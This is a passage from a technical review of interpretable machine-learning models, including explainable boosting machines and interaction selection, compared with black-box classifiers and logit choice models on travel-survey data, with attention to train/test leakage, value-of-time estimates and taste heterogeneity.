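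FAST is quick because it uses running totals to score each combination of cuts without rereading the data. In a simulation with 10,000 rows and 11 true pairs, it ranked ten of them at the top and took about ten seconds, while the most accurate alternative took almost a week. In a much harder simulation with 100 predictors and 1,000 true interactions, FAST needed a million rows or more to rank the pairs well. Few surveys are that large, so the pairs it picks from a long questionnaire may be unreliable.

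A newer approach, described in *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (Jia, Singh and colleagues, 2026), uses a black box to find candidate interactions. It first gives the data to the tabular foundation model TabPFN. For each row, an attribution method hides different sets of predictors and identifies which combinations affect TabPFN's prediction. The combinations that appear most often across rows become terms in an EBM. TabPFN is not used in the final predictions, so the EBM is still transparent if it is small enough.

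Jia and colleagues compared their method, TabDistill, with FAST on 79 datasets, each with fewer than 2,000 rows and ten predictors. They ranked nine selection methods by the accuracy of the resulting EBMs, with lower ranks being better. For numeric outcomes, measured by mean absolute error, TabDistill's average rank was 1.8 and FAST's was 3.6 with a single interaction term. With eight terms, the ranks were 4.2 and 4.9. For categorical outcomes, TabDistill's advantage in AUC disappeared at five and six terms.

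Ranks don't show how large the differences in accuracy are, and the main comparison didn't include an EBM without interactions. Counting terms also favours TabDistill, because it can use three-way terms and FAST can use only pairs. In one example, which predicted the prices of used Fiats with ten terms, the average error was €536 with TabDistill and €540 with FAST, a difference of less than 1%.

### Accuracy with and without pairs

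TabArena's scores don't separate what an EBM gains from its curves from what it gains from its pairs. Chang, Caruana and Goldenberg (2021), in *NODE-GAM*, ran the EBM both ways on eight datasets, with five-fold cross-validation:

| Dataset | Measure | EBM, curves only | EBM with pairs | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Churn | AUC | 0.850 | 0.850 | 0.847 |
| Support2 | AUC | 0.815 | 0.826 | 0.823 |
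| MIMIC2 | AUC | 0.835 | 0.848 | 0.844 |
| MIMIC3 | AUC | 0.809 | 0.821 | 0.819 |
| Income | AUC | 0.927 | 0.928 | 0.928 |
| Credit | AUC | 0.974 | 0.982 | 0.978 |
| Wine | RMSE | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| Bikeshare | RMSE | 100.0 | 50.1 | 49.2 |

On the six yes/no outcomes, pairwise interactions added between 0 and 0.013 to the AUC. That was enough for the EBM to equal or beat XGBoost on all six, although most of the gains are about as large as the variation between folds. On bike rentals, the interactions halved the error. Rentals peak at the morning and evening commute on working days but around midday on days off, so a single curve for the hour averages the two patterns and fits neither kind of day.

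Adding pairwise interaction terms didn't close the whole gap with black-box models on bike rentals. An unrestricted neural network reached an error of 36.2, lower than XGBoost's 49.2.

Lou and colleagues had found much the same in 2013, using random forests as the black box. Across five numeric outcomes, error was on average 16% lower than the additive model's when pairs were added, and 17% lower with a random forest. Across five yes/no outcomes, it was 19% lower with pairs and 21% lower with a random forest. The gains again varied widely between tasks. Pairs cut the error rate from 17.8% to 8.6% on a letter-recognition task, but only from 28.8% to 28.2% on a physics task. The models with pairs were also hard to read, since they included every possible pair on the smaller tables and up to 1,000 on the wider ones.

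Adding a few pairwise interaction terms can be as unhelpful as adding many. *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* tested zero to nine pairs in an EBM trained on loan records.

 The largest improvement in F1 that this 2025 paper reports is 0.4%, and it took all nine pairs to get there.

### Beyond pairs

Some outcomes depend on three or more predictors jointly. If y is the product of three fair 0/1 answers, main effects explain 43% of its variance, pairwise interactions another 43%, and the three-way interaction the remaining 14%. If the answers are coded −1/+1 instead, the three-way interaction explains all the variance in their product, and a model limited to pairwise interactions predicts no better than the average.

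*Gradient Boosting with Kolmogorov–Arnold Units for Interpretable Regression beyond Pairwise Interactions* (Cheon, Joo and Lee, 2026) introduces MJBoost, a boosting method that can learn interactions of any order. Each round adds up one curve per predictor and passes the sum through an outer curve, which creates the interactions. For example, squaring a + b gives a² + 2ab + b², which contains the product ab. This structure also lets the software compute the model's functional ANOVA exactly.

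One study compared the full model with restricted versions on seven datasets. The error was on average 76% higher with main effects only and 16% higher with units limited to two predictors. Two engineering problems accounted for most of the 16% increase. The limit to two predictors raised the error by 65% for the noise of an aircraft wing section and by 32% for the energy efficiency of buildings. It raised the error by only 2% to 5% for house prices, power-plant output, the age of abalone and the strength of concrete.

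Cheon and colleagues then tested MJBoost on 35 numeric outcomes. It was significantly more accurate than a default EBM on 21 and less accurate on two. On 32 yes/no outcomes, the two models performed almost equally well. Mean AUC was 0.893 for MJBoost, 0.895 for the EBM and 0.894 for tuned boosted trees. These results give little evidence that predicting yes/no outcomes requires interactions between more than two variables.

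A full MJBoost model is not strictly transparent, because nobody can plot its higher-order part, but that part is usually small. On the numeric outcomes, main effects and pairwise interactions together reproduced a median of 99.2% of the variance of the model's predictions.

A small interaction matters more when the outcome is more predictable. Suppose a genuine three-way interaction, uncorrelated with the other terms, accounts for 1% of the variance of a model's predictions. If the model's R-squared is 0.99, as it might be for an engineering problem, dropping the interaction roughly doubles the unexplained variance and raises the RMSE by 41%. If the R-squared is 0.30, close to the best result for life satisfaction in the German panel, dropping it raises the RMSE by only 0.2%, because most of the error in a wellbeing survey comes from things that the predictors don't capture.

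### The evidence from surveys and choices

None of these comparisons of models with and without interaction terms uses a behavioural survey. The closest dataset is probably Income, which appears to be the well-known extract from the US census. Adding pairwise interaction terms raised the AUC on that dataset by 0.001.

Choice modellers have built interactions into transparent or partly transparent models in several ways. *RUMBoost* (Salvadé and Hillel, 2024) replaces each weight in a logit's utility with a sum of boosted trees, and shows how to extend the model to interactions between attributes. *Neural-Bayesian Structure Learning for Discrete Choice Modeling* (2026) presents a method that learns which attributes interact while estimating the choice model, using travel data from Seoul and London. The talk *Weak teachers* describes using a fitted tree ensemble to choose what goes into a logit's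 utilities, which greatly improved predictions of travel mode. That improvement comes from the whole new specification, so it doesn't measure the value of interactions alone.

An easy, clean test on a survey would be to fit the same EBM to the same answers with and without pairwise terms, splitting the data by person. The general results suggest a small gain for yes/no answers, but travel choices could differ if, for instance, the effect of a fare depends strongly on income.

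### How many pairs can a reader take in?

Without interaction terms, a reader can see the whole effect of age in one plot. Each pairwise interaction that includes age adds a surface, which the reader has to combine with that plot. One EBM of bike rentals spread the effect of the hour of day over a curve and seven surfaces.

Schneider, Bischl and Thomas (2023), in *Multi-Objective Optimization of Performance and Interpretability of Tabular Supervised Machine Learning Models*, propose measuring how hard a model is to read by the share of possible variable pairs that interact. They also count indirect links, so if age interacts with income and income with health, age and health count as an interacting pair too. By that rule, the hour and the seven variables it interacts with form a group of eight, with 28 interacting pairs.

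Locally additive models are meant to keep the plots simple. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) introduces a version called CALM, which replaces surfaces with a few curves per predictor. In its bike-rental model, the hour has one curve for working days and one for days off. At 8 am, the working-day curve adds 246 rentals to the prediction, while the day-off curve subtracts 122.

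CALM's training procedure fits a black box and checks how much each predictor's effect varies between rows, to find where a predictor needs more than one curve. It then grows a small decision tree that separates the rows into regions where the effect is more uniform. It keeps only the trees that help reproduce the black box's predictions, then fits the curves to the real outcomes. With two levels of splits, a curve can depend on two other predictors, so CALM can represent some three-way interactions that an EBM with only pairwise interactions can't.

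On 24 datasets, CALM was more accurate than an EBM without pairs on 11 and level on 13. Compared with an EBM with pairs, it was more accurate on one, less accurate on 11 and level on 12, where the difference was within the variation between folds. CALM added about eight curves per dataset, whereas the EBM with pairs used about 15 surfaces. CALM's plots are therefore simpler, but it loses some accuracy, mainly on numeric outcomes, which made up eight of the 11 datasets where it was less accurate.

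The CALM paper also reports a study in which 25 people answered questions about how the bike-rental prediction changes with the hour. They answered 54% correctly with CALM's curves and 34% with an EBM-style curve and heat maps. Among the 13 who described themselves as advanced or expert in machine learning, the figures were 65% and 31%. The study was small and didn't balance the order in which people saw the two displays. Still, if people with that much experience get about two thirds of the questions about one predictor wrong, a model with 15 surfaces is hard to call transparent. The result doesn't establish a maximum number of pairs, but a sensible rule is to add them one at a time and stop when the validation score no longer improves by an amount that matters.

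Readers also need the model to include the right pairs, which is uncertain when predictors are correlated. If age interacts with income, and income is strongly correlated with education, then age and education will seem to interact too. Either pair may predict almost equally well, but they support different explanations of people's behaviour. Lou and colleagues simulated this situation with correlations of 0.5 and 0.95. FAST could pick up a false pair, but the false pair's weight in the model shrank quickly once the true pair was available. This correction requires the true pair to be among the candidates, and a short list may leave it out.

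Small changes in the data can also alter which interactions are selected. When Jia and colleagues chose eight interactions from 400 samples instead of 500, only 60% of FAST's choices and 75% of TabDistill's stayed the same. CALM was more stable. For 77% of predictors, all five refits on different subsets of the data agreed on whether to split the curve, though this figure includes predictors that never needed a split, on which agreement is easy. A researcher who wants to interpret a pair, and not only predict with it, should refit the model on several resamples of respondents and check how often the pair is selected.

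## How much accuracy do logit models give up on travel surveys?

Researchers have compared logit models with black-box predictors on travel data since the 1990s, and the gaps they report range from nothing to 35 percentage points of accuracy. Faulty tests produced the largest gaps. In tests on people whose data wasn't used to fit the models, the best black box usually classified 2 to 6 more trips per 100 correctly than the logit model did, partly because logit models left out useful terms.

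### From utilities to probabilities

The logit formula follows from an assumption about what the researcher can't observe. A traveller's utility for option *i* is

Uᵢ = Vᵢ + εᵢ,

where V is the part the model calculates from things like price and journey time, and ε is everything else, such as a dislike of crowds. The traveller picks the option with the highest U. Given a car and a train, they drive if ε(train) is less than ε(car) + d, where d = V(car) − V(train).

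The multinomial logit assumes that the ε terms are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a long right tail. The probability that a Gumbel variable falls below x is exp(−e^(−x)). For a given ε(car), the probability that the train loses is therefore exp(−e^(−(ε(car) + d))). Averaging this over all values of ε(car), with the substitution t = e^(−ε(car)), gives

P(car) = ∫₀^∞ e^(−t) · exp(−t·e^(−d)) dt = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)).

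Multiplying the top and bottom by exp(V(car)) turns this into exp(V(car)) / (exp(V(car)) + exp(V(train))), the multinomial logit for two options.

Suppose a model gives each minute a weight of −0.05 and each euro a weight of −0.10, and adds a constant of 0.4 for the car:

| Option | Time | Cost | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 30 min | €12 | 0.4 − 1.5 − 1.2 = −2.3 |
| Train | 40 min | €8 | −2.0 − 0.8 = −2.8 |

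The difference d is 0.5, so the probability of driving is 1/(1 + e^(−0.5)), or 62%. If the train became ten minutes faster, the utilities would be equal and the probability would fall to 50%.

The log-odds of driving are simply d:

ln(P(car)/P(train)) = 0.4 − 0.05 × (difference in time) − 0.10 × (difference in cost).

The usual logit is an additive model in which each predictor's shape function is a straight line. It should be less accurate than an EBM when effects curve, and less accurate than boosted trees when predictors also interact in ways the logit doesn't include. A choice modeller can add curves and interactions by hand, for example by using the logarithm of time or dividing cost by income. Published comparisons differ a lot in how much of this work the researchers did.

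### A benchmark of 105 classifiers

The largest comparison on travel surveys is now more than five years old. In *Comparing hundreds of machine learning classifiers and discrete choice models*, Wang, Mo and colleagues (2021) tested 105 classifiers from 12 families. Three were choice models: a multinomial logit, a mixed logit and a nested logit, which lets similar options share part of the error term ε. They used data from a US national household survey, London travel diaries and a stated preference survey in Singapore.

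The researchers drew samples of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 observations where the data allowed. They predicted travel mode in all three surveys, and also car ownership and trip purpose in the American one. This gave 1,394 combinations of classifier, dataset, sample size and outcome. They used five-fold cross-validation for each combination, training and testing 6,970 models in total.

Average accuracy was 57.8% for deep neural networks, 57.0% for boosting and 54.4% for the choice models. These averages are the source of the often-quoted gap of 3 to 4 points. They include many poor black boxes as well as good ones, so the gap between the logit and the best classifiers is wider. These are the accuracies for travel mode, averaged over sample sizes:

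| Model | US | London | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|
| LogitBoost | 54.4% | 76.6% | 58.3% |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 51.3% | 74.3% | 55.5% |
| Penalised logistic regression | 49.0% | 73.4% | not in the top ten |
| Nested logit | 46.7% | 69.3% | 52.7% |
| Multinomial logit | 46.6% | 69.2% | 52.6% |
| Share of the most common mode | 45.3% | 44.1% | 44.7% |

The penalised logistic regression is linear, like the multinomial logit, but it was 2.5 points more accurate in the US and 4.2 points more accurate in London. These gains cover about half of the gap between the multinomial logit and gradient-boosted trees in the US and about four fifths of it in London, so most of the London gap is a difference between two linear models.

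Wang and colleagues suggest two reasons. Choice modellers tend to include few terms so that they can estimate each weight reliably. Biogeme, the software they used for the choice models, also made it hard to add a penalty on large weights, which protects a model with dozens of predictors from overfitting.

LogitBoost, the top-ranked classifier, is also simpler in form than its rank suggests. It adds up decision trees with one split each, so it is an additive model with stepped curves, like an EBM without pairwise terms. A person could plot those curves, but with 40 or 50 predictors and several travel modes there would be too many to take in. Its lead over ordinary gradient boosting is odd, because larger trees can represent any sum of one-split trees. Tuning or a software detail probably explains the lead, so the result is weak evidence that interactions don't matter.

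The researchers used standard specifications for the choice models, partly because these models were slow to train. The mixed logit could not finish within ten hours on 10,000 observations, so they ran it only on samples of 1,000 and let only its constants vary between people. They expect richer choice models would have done better.

The accuracy gap grew with sample size. Gradient-boosted trees were 6.0 points more accurate than the multinomial logit with 1,000 observations, 6.8 with 10,000 and 7.7 with 100,000, although the largest samples did not include Singapore. A large neural network with five hidden layers was 1.3 points less accurate than the logit with 1,000 observations and 6.8 points more accurate with 100,000.

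### Trips that leak into the test set

Wang and colleagues also collected results from 35 earlier studies, in which ensembles such as random forests and boosted trees beat the logits by about 15 to 20 points, several times the gap in their own experiments. Different datasets and more careful tuning may account for some of the difference, but much of it has a less flattering explanation.

A commuter who drives to work on Monday usually drives home, and does the same on Tuesday. A travel diary records these trips as rows with the same distance, age and income, and nearly always the same mode. If researchers assign trips to the training and test sets at random, some of the commuter's trips will end up in each. A deep decision tree can isolate the training rows and predict the same mode for the test rows. Its high score is then weak evidence of how well it would predict a new traveller's choices,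 a problem called leakage. A logit has one weight for distance and one for age, so it can't memorise individual travellers and gains little from leakage.

In *A systematic review of machine learning classification methodologies*, Hillel, Bierlaire and colleagues (2021) identified ten common limitations in machine learning studies of travel mode and judged five of them likely to bias performance estimates. All 13 studies in their review that used complete travel diaries split the data by trip.

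To measure how much this matters, Hillel (2020, *New perspectives on the performance of machine learning classifiers*) searched three travel diaries for matching trips: return journeys, repeated journeys and journeys that household members made together. He then simulated random test sets containing a tenth of the trips. In a six-week diary, 96% of the test trips had a match in the training data with the same mode. The figure was 65% for a six-day Dutch diary and 68% for a one-day London diary. Even a single day contains many matches, because people return home and families travel together.

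Hillel also repeated the analysis in Hagenauer and Helbich (2017), *A comparative study of machine learning classifiers for modeling travel mode choice*, which used the Dutch diary. These are the accuracies:

| Model | Original study | Hillel, split by trip | Hillel, split by person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 56.1% | 57.8% | 57.7% |
| Neural network | 60.6% | 61.3% | 60.9% |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 80.1% | 81.4% | 61.4% |
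| Random forest | 91.4% | 91.4% | 58.3% |

Keeping each person's trips together reduced the random forest's lead over logistic regression from 34 points to less than one. The boosted trees kept a lead of 3.7 points.

Resampling had made the leak worse. Hagenauer and Helbich balanced the data so that every mode had the same number of trips, which turned 9,300 public transport trips into 57,652. Each of those trips appeared about six times on average, and its copies could end up in both the training and test sets. When Hillel used the original trips and split them by person, logistic regression was 65.9% accurate, the random forest 68.7% and the boosted trees 68.8%.

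The six-week diary had another kind of leak, because the predictors included the recorded duration and cost of each trip, which nobody can know before the trip takes place. Distance divided by duration gives speed, and someone who took 50 minutes to cover four kilometres almost certainly walked. In Hillel's rerun, the random forest's accuracy fell from 87.9% to 66.3% after he split the data by household, and to 61.1% after he also removed the recorded durations and costs. Logistic regression's accuracy fell from 67.1% to 63.9% and then to 58.2%, so the gap between the two models shrank from about 21 percentage points to 3.

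Whether a model should be allowed to recognise a traveller depends on how it will be used. A phone app that predicts its users' next trips can learn from their past ones, so a fair test would train on earlier days and predict later ones. Planners who want to know who will use a new railway line need predictions for people who never kept a travel diary, so they should split the data by person, or by household if relatives travel together.

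Some leakage may remain in the benchmark of 105 classifiers, because Wang and colleagues sampled individual trips and don't mention keeping each person's trips together. In Singapore, 2,003 people gave 11,613 answers, so a sample of 10,000 would contain several answers from almost everyone. The problem would be negligible in a sample of 1,000 from the 781,831 American trips.

### Weak baselines and unequal tuning

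Even with a correct split, the comparison is unfair if the logit is too simple. *When Do Typed Decision Models Work in Transportation?* (2026) uses a multinomial logit with time, cost, headway (the interval between departures) and a constant for each mode. Time has the same weight for all modes, so a minute of driving counts the same as a minute on a train. Cost doesn't interact with income, so an extra ten francs deters rich and poor travellers equally. This is a reasonable reference point, but choice modellers routinely relax both restrictions. A black box might beat this logit only by capturing an effect that an extra readable term could also capture.

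The London data show how much the logit's specification can matter. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, boosted trees led the multinomial logit by 5.1 points on these data. Martín-Baos and colleagues (2023), in *A prediction and behavioural analysis of machine learning methods*, used the same diaries with a fuller logit, which had separate terms for walking to the station, riding the train, riding the bus and waiting between connections, as well as the traveller's characteristics. The boosted trees were about as accurate as before, at 74.7%, but the logit reached 72.5%, narrowing the gap to 2.2 points. The two studies used different samples and splits, so the specification may not explain the whole change.

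Tuning can favour either the logit or the black box. Wang and colleagues did not tune each classifier carefully, and their random forest had only ten trees, where a hundred or more is usual, so their figures may understate what a black box can do. Martín-Baos and colleagues tried 1,000 settings when tuning their machine learning models, but used one set of linear utilities for the logit on each survey.

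The logit equivalent of tuning is a search over specifications: whether to take the logarithm of time, which weights should differ between modes, and which predictors should interact. A fair comparison would put as much effort into this search as into choosing a tree's depth. The search doesn't necessarily close the accuracy gap. Martín-Baos and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Hillel and colleagues in which XGBoost still beat choice models specified with a computer's help.

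### The gap in cleaner tests

Martín-Baos and colleagues kept each person's trips on one side of the split and reported a score based on probabilities as well as accuracy. That score is the geometric mean of the probabilities a model gave to the chosen modes, and minus its logarithm is the log-loss. The table gives accuracy followed by log-loss on the test data:

| Model | Switzerland | Netherlands | London |
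|---|---|---|---|
| Multinomial logit | 72.0%, 0.660 | 65.9%, 0.813 | 72.5%, 0.716 |
| Random forest | 78.2%, 0.541 | 69.0%, 0.744 | 73.6%, 0.690 |
| XGBoost | 77.6%, 0.519 | 69.8%, 0.719 | 74.7%, 0.657 |
| Neural network, one hidden layer | 75.5%, 0.718 | 69.0%, 0.741 | 74.3%, 0.673 |

XGBoost was more accurate than the logit in all three surveys, by 5.6, 3.9 and 2.2 percentage points, and it had the lowest log-loss in each. The gap was widest in the Swiss survey, but that survey is also by far the smallest, so its estimate is the least certain.

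The Swiss neural network's accuracy was 3.5 percentage points higher than the logit's, but its log-loss was worse, so it must have given a high probability to the wrong option on some trips.

Planners usually need reliable probabilities because they add them up over travellers to forecast how many people will use each mode. Assigning every traveller to their most likely mode instead undercounts rare modes. On the Dutch data, Hillel found that a black-box classifier used this way predicted 5,494 public transport trips when people had made 9,300. Wang and colleagues used accuracy because some of their classifiers, such as nearest neighbours, don't model probabilities, so their benchmark can't show how large the gap is in log-loss.

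Martín-Baos and colleagues also created 12 artificial datasets, where they knew how the simulated travellers chose. In one of them, travellers followed a logit with linear utilities, and a perfect model could have predicted about 66.8% of the choices in the test set. The multinomial logit predicted 66.3%, XGBoost 65.8% and the neural network 66.9%. When the logit has the right form, there is no further pattern for a black box to learn. The gaps on the real surveys therefore suggest that the linear utilities left something out, such as a curve or an interaction.

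The comparison by Muñoz and colleagues from September 2026 also splits the data by person, and it includes logits with more flexible shapes. The figures are log-likelihoods on the test data, where closer to zero is better:

| Model | SwissMetro (stated) | Covid vaccines (stated) | West Yorkshire (revealed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multinomial logit | −1,246 | −3,468 | −1,150 |
| Best other logit | −1,244 | −3,425 | −1,101 |
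| Random forest | −1,073 | −3,438 | −1,125 |
| Neural network | −1,234 | −3,388 | −1,138 |
| XGBoost | −1,156 | −3,364 | −1,149 |

The best model on the West Yorkshire trips was Scobit, a logit that keeps the readable utilities but lets the curve that turns utility into probability be lopsided. Its lead over the random forest was only 2%, and the survey had 415 participants, so the test set contained about 83 people. A different test set could easily have reversed the order.

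On SwissMetro, the random forest's log-likelihood was 14% better than the multinomial logit's, and more flexible logits barely improved on the multinomial logit. A different curve can't make up for a missing interaction between, say, fare and income. The study doesn't test whether adding such interactions would close the gap, and it leaves out mixed logits.

Of these three surveys, the gap is largest on one of stated choices, and the black boxes were less accurate than the logit models on the only survey of actual trips. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, however, the gap between boosted trees and the logit was smallest for the stated choices in Singapore. Whether a survey covers stated choices or actual trips is therefore a poor guide to the size of the gap.

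No one kind of black box is reliably best. The random forest performed best on SwissMetro, but on the vaccine survey it did worse than three of the five logits. Analysts should choose models on validation data, because reporting only the best of three black boxes on the test set will overstate the gap, and picking the best of five logits the same way will understate it.

### Tabular foundation models and choice data

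Tabular foundation models lead general benchmarks, but evidence on travel choices is scarce. The closest test appears to be *Tabular Foundation Models for Discrete Choice Estimation* (2026), which uses consumers' purchase histories. It compares TabPFN to a multinomial logit with the same weights for everyone and to a hierarchical Bayesian model that estimates separate tastes for each consumer.

Choice data don't suit these models in their usual form. TabPFN treats each row as a separate case, but the options in a choice compete. A train fare of €8 is attractive if driving costs €12 but not if it costs €3. If each option has its own row, that row doesn't include the competing price unless someone adds it, and the predicted probabilities for the options may not add up to one.

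The researchers therefore rewrote the data so that each row also described the rival options, or so that the model compared options in pairs. They also encoded information about each consumer's tastes. After these changes, they found TabPFN an effective alternative to the hierarchical Bayesian model, without retraining the network. The result may not carry over to mode choice, because a shopper's purchase history contains many choices by the same person, whereas a model built on a travel survey often has to predict the choices of people who are not in its data.

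### Forecasts of mode shares

Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *Modeling Stated Preference for Mobility-on-Demand Transit*, point out that transport researchers usually care more about the total share of each mode, or about how travellers respond to prices and times, than about predicting individual choices. They compared logit and machine-learning models on stated choices and found that a random forest was the most accurate but could imply unreasonable responses to changes in the service.

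Martín-Baos and colleagues found a similar pattern: XGBoost and random forests predicted individual choices best but gave worse estimates of mode shares and of what people would pay. The problem with mode shares appeared mainly when conditions changed. In the artificial data, nearly all the models reproduced the existing shares to within about half a percentage point. The researchers then shifted the attributes of one option so far that about half of the cases fell outside the range of the training data:

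| Average error in forecast shares (percentage points) | Linear utilities | Curved utilities |
|---|---|---|
| Multinomial logit | 0.7 | 3.3 |
| Neural network | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| XGBoost | 4.7 | 4.4 |
| Random forest | 6.0 | 7.8 |

Decision trees can't extrapolate. If no fare in the training data is above €20, a tree never splits above €20 and treats a fare of €30 as if it were €20. The logit's straight line keeps falling beyond that point. This helps only if the true effect is roughly straight, and the logit's error grew more than fourfold when it wasn't. The neural network did well in both cases, so being a black box doesn't by itself explain the trees' errors.

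This matters because transport planners often want forecasts for conditions that don't exist yet, such as a new toll or a faster line. A random split of a survey only tests predictions under existing conditions, so it can't detect this weakness.

### What people would pay to save time

Willingness to pay is the amount of money that would exactly offset a change in something else, such as journey time. For time, it is

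value of time = (∂V/∂time) / (∂V/∂cost).

In a logit with linear utilities, the two derivatives are the weights. In the example of the car and the train, the value of time is 0.05/0.10, or €0.50 a minute (€30 an hour). Making the train ten minutes faster and €5 more expensive would leave it as attractive as before. Governments use such values to decide whether a new road or railway is worth its cost.

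Boosted trees trained only to predict the choice have no V in this sense, so researchers use the predicted probability instead. In a logit, the derivative of P with respect to time is P(1 − P) times the weight on time, and the same factor appears in the derivative with respect to cost. The factor cancels, so the ratio of the probability derivatives equals the value of time. For a black box, researchers approximate each derivative by moving the predictor a small distance *h* in both directions:

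∂P/∂x ≈ (P(x + h) − P(x − h)) / 2h.

This works for smooth curves but not for trees, whose predictions change in steps. Suppose a model splits the train's journey time at 35 and 45 minutes and its fare at €6 and €10. For a traveller with a 40-minute journey and an €8 fare, changing the time by two minutes or the fare by 50 cents has no effect on the prediction. Both estimated derivatives are therefore zero, and the value of time is zero divided by zero. If only the fare change has no effect, the value is infinite. If a few unusual travellers have made one step go the wrong way, the value is negative.

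These failures are common in practice. In the Swiss survey, Martín-Baos and colleagues got no valid estimate for 57% of travellers with XGBoost and 50% with the random forest, compared with under 1% with the neural network. For car journeys in London, the median of the valid estimates was about £42 an hour with the logit and £49 with the neural network. With XGBoost, the most accurate model on that survey, it was −£10, which would mean that the typical driver would pay to spend longer on the road.

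Nobody knows the true values for real travellers, so the £42 may also be wrong. The artificial data allow a check because their true values are known. When the true value was 1.0 and utilities were linear, the median estimate was 0.99 with the logit, 0.97 with the neural network, 0.92 with XGBoost and 0.48 with the random forest. When utilities were curved and the true value was 0.5, the logit's estimate was 0.70, or 40% too high, because its formula, though readable, had the wrong shape.

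A logit model can even get the sign of an estimate wrong. When Martín-Baos and colleagues left distance out of the car's utility in the Swiss survey, the estimated value of time became negative. Swiss travellers tend to drive on long journeys, which are also expensive, so without a distance term the weight on cost reflected that preference. The mistake was easy to find because anyone could read the weight on cost and see that it had the wrong sign. When they added distance, the estimated value of time became plausible.

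The steps cause this problem, not the model's complexity. An EBM is transparent, but its curves also move in steps from bin to bin, so it would also give zero or undefined values of time. So would a boosted choice model such as RUMBoost, unless someone smooths its curves. An analyst can get fewer undefined values by measuring the effect of a larger change, such as ten minutes instead of two, but this averages over any real change in the value of time within those ten minutes.

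## Do differences between respondents widen the gap?

Most of the logit models in the travel comparisons gave everyone the same weight for a minute of travel time or a euro of cost. Choice modellers call differences in these weights between people taste heterogeneity. Some of these differences are related to traits that a survey records, such as age or income. Black boxes can find those patterns without the analyst specifying them, so the patterns widen the gap unless the analyst builds them into the transparent model. The remaining differences are unrelated to any recorded trait. They make new respondents harder to predict for every kind of model, and only a person's earlier choices can reveal them.

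### Two groups with opposite tastes

Suppose a bus company asks people whether they would switch to a cheaper but slower service. Half are short of money, and for them the new service has a utility 2 higher than the old one. The other half are short of time, and for them it is 2 lower. By the logit formula, each person in the first group has a 1/(1 + e^(−2)), or 88%, chance of accepting, and each person in the second has a 12% chance.

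In a pooled logit, which has the same weights for everyone, the two groups cancel out. The best it can do is predict 50% for each person, for a log-loss of 0.693. If the survey records the group, coded as +1 or −1, the analyst can add an interaction between group and offer with a weight of 2. Everyone then gets the right probability, and the log-loss falls to

−(0.881 × ln 0.881 + 0.119 × ln 0.119) = 0.365.

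No model can predict better than that, because only chance variation remains. Boosted trees could reach this ceiling with a single split on the group. Comparing them with the pooled logit would therefore show a gap of 0.328, which adding one readable term to the logit would remove.

If nobody recorded the group, boosted trees also predict 50% for a new respondent. Flexibility doesn't help, because people in the two groups look identical in the data. An earlier choice does help. Someone who accepted a similar offer before belongs to the first group with a probability of 88%, so the probability that they accept the next one is 0.88 × 0.88 + 0.12 × 0.12, or 79%. The same calculation gives the expected log-loss for other kinds of information:

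| Information about the respondent | Expected log-loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.693 |
| A trait that matches the group for 80% of people | 0.585 |
| One earlier choice | 0.514 |
| Two earlier choices | 0.455 |
| Five earlier choices | 0.383 |
| The group itself | 0.365 |

Surveys seldom record a taste directly, so the second row is probably the most realistic. Even if income correctly indicated whether a respondent was short of money 80% of the time, it would recover only a third of the possible improvement. One earlier choice by the same respondent recovers more than half.

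### Averaging over tastes that no column records

A mixed logit describes unrecorded differences with a probability distribution. Instead of one weight for journey time, it has an average weight and a spread around it. For a new person, the predicted probability of option *i* is the ordinary logit probability averaged over all the tastes that person might have:

P(i) = ∫ P(i | β) f(β) dβ.

Here β is a set of weights and *f* is their distribution in the population. A latent class model uses a few types of people instead of a continuous distribution. Each type *q* has its own weights and makes up a share π of the population:

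P(i) = Σ_q π_q P(i | β_q).

The bus example is a latent class model with two types and shares of 0.5.

The integral in a mixed logit usually has no exact solution, as *An Early Stopping Bayesian Data Assimilation Approach for Mixed-Logit Estimation* (2021) notes. Software therefore draws many random sets of weights from *f*, computes the logit probability for each, and averages the results.

Estimating the distribution of weights is much easier when each person made several choices. For every possible set of weights, the software multiplies the probabilities of all of one person's choices, then averages these products over the distribution. In the bus example, a person gives the same answer to two such offers with probability 0.79, whereas the pooled logit implies 0.50. The model with two types therefore fits repeated answers far better, but both models make the same prediction for any single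 answer by a stranger.

Hierarchical models estimate the population's distribution and each person's own weights together. Someone with two recorded choices gets weights close to the average, while someone with fifty gets weights that depend mostly on their own choices. *Variational Bayesian Inference for Mixed Logit Models* (2019) covers Bayesian methods for estimating such models, including versions in which a person's tastes also vary from one choice to the next. Analysts can also apply Bayes' rule to a finished latent class model, multiplying each type's share by the probability of the person's earlier choices under that type, then rescaling the shares to add up to one.

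### New people and known people

Hess and van Cranenburgh (2025), in *Model fit vs prediction performance*, measured how much these models gain in each situation. One of their datasets contains 11,022 GPS-tracked trips by 373 people, who chose among six modes of travel. They held out a fifth of the people at a time, along with the last four trips of everyone else. The table gives the average probability each model assigned to the mode the person chose. The columns cover different trips, so results can be compared only within a column.

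| Model | New person, no earlier trips used | New person's fourth held-out trip, after three | Known person, with a median of 23 earlier trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multinomial logit | 77.8% | 76.2% | 77.4% |
| Latent class, three types | 76.6% | 79.1% | 82.5% |
| Mixed logit | 73.9% | 81.5% | 85.7% |

Of the three models, the mixed logit was the worst at predicting for new people and the best for people whose earlier trips it had observed. Most of the benefit came from the first few trips. Observing one trip by a new person raised the model's average probability by about 6 points, and observing three raised it by 9.

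On the training data, the mixed logit's log-likelihood was 986 points better than the multinomial logit's, so an analyst who chose by fit alone would have picked the worse model for new people. All of the mixed logit's advantage came from reproducing how similar each person's choices were to one another. When Hess and van Cranenburgh scored the same training trips one at a time, it did worse than the multinomial logit.

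The mixed logit predicted new people less well than the multinomial logit did, although the bus example suggests the two should tie. The mixed logit can explain repeated choices only by stable tastes, but people also repeat choices for other reasons, such as return journeys. Fitting the model to this repetition exaggerated how much people differ in their liking for each mode, which distorted the predictions for new people. In simulated data where tastes were stable, the two models predicted new people equally well.

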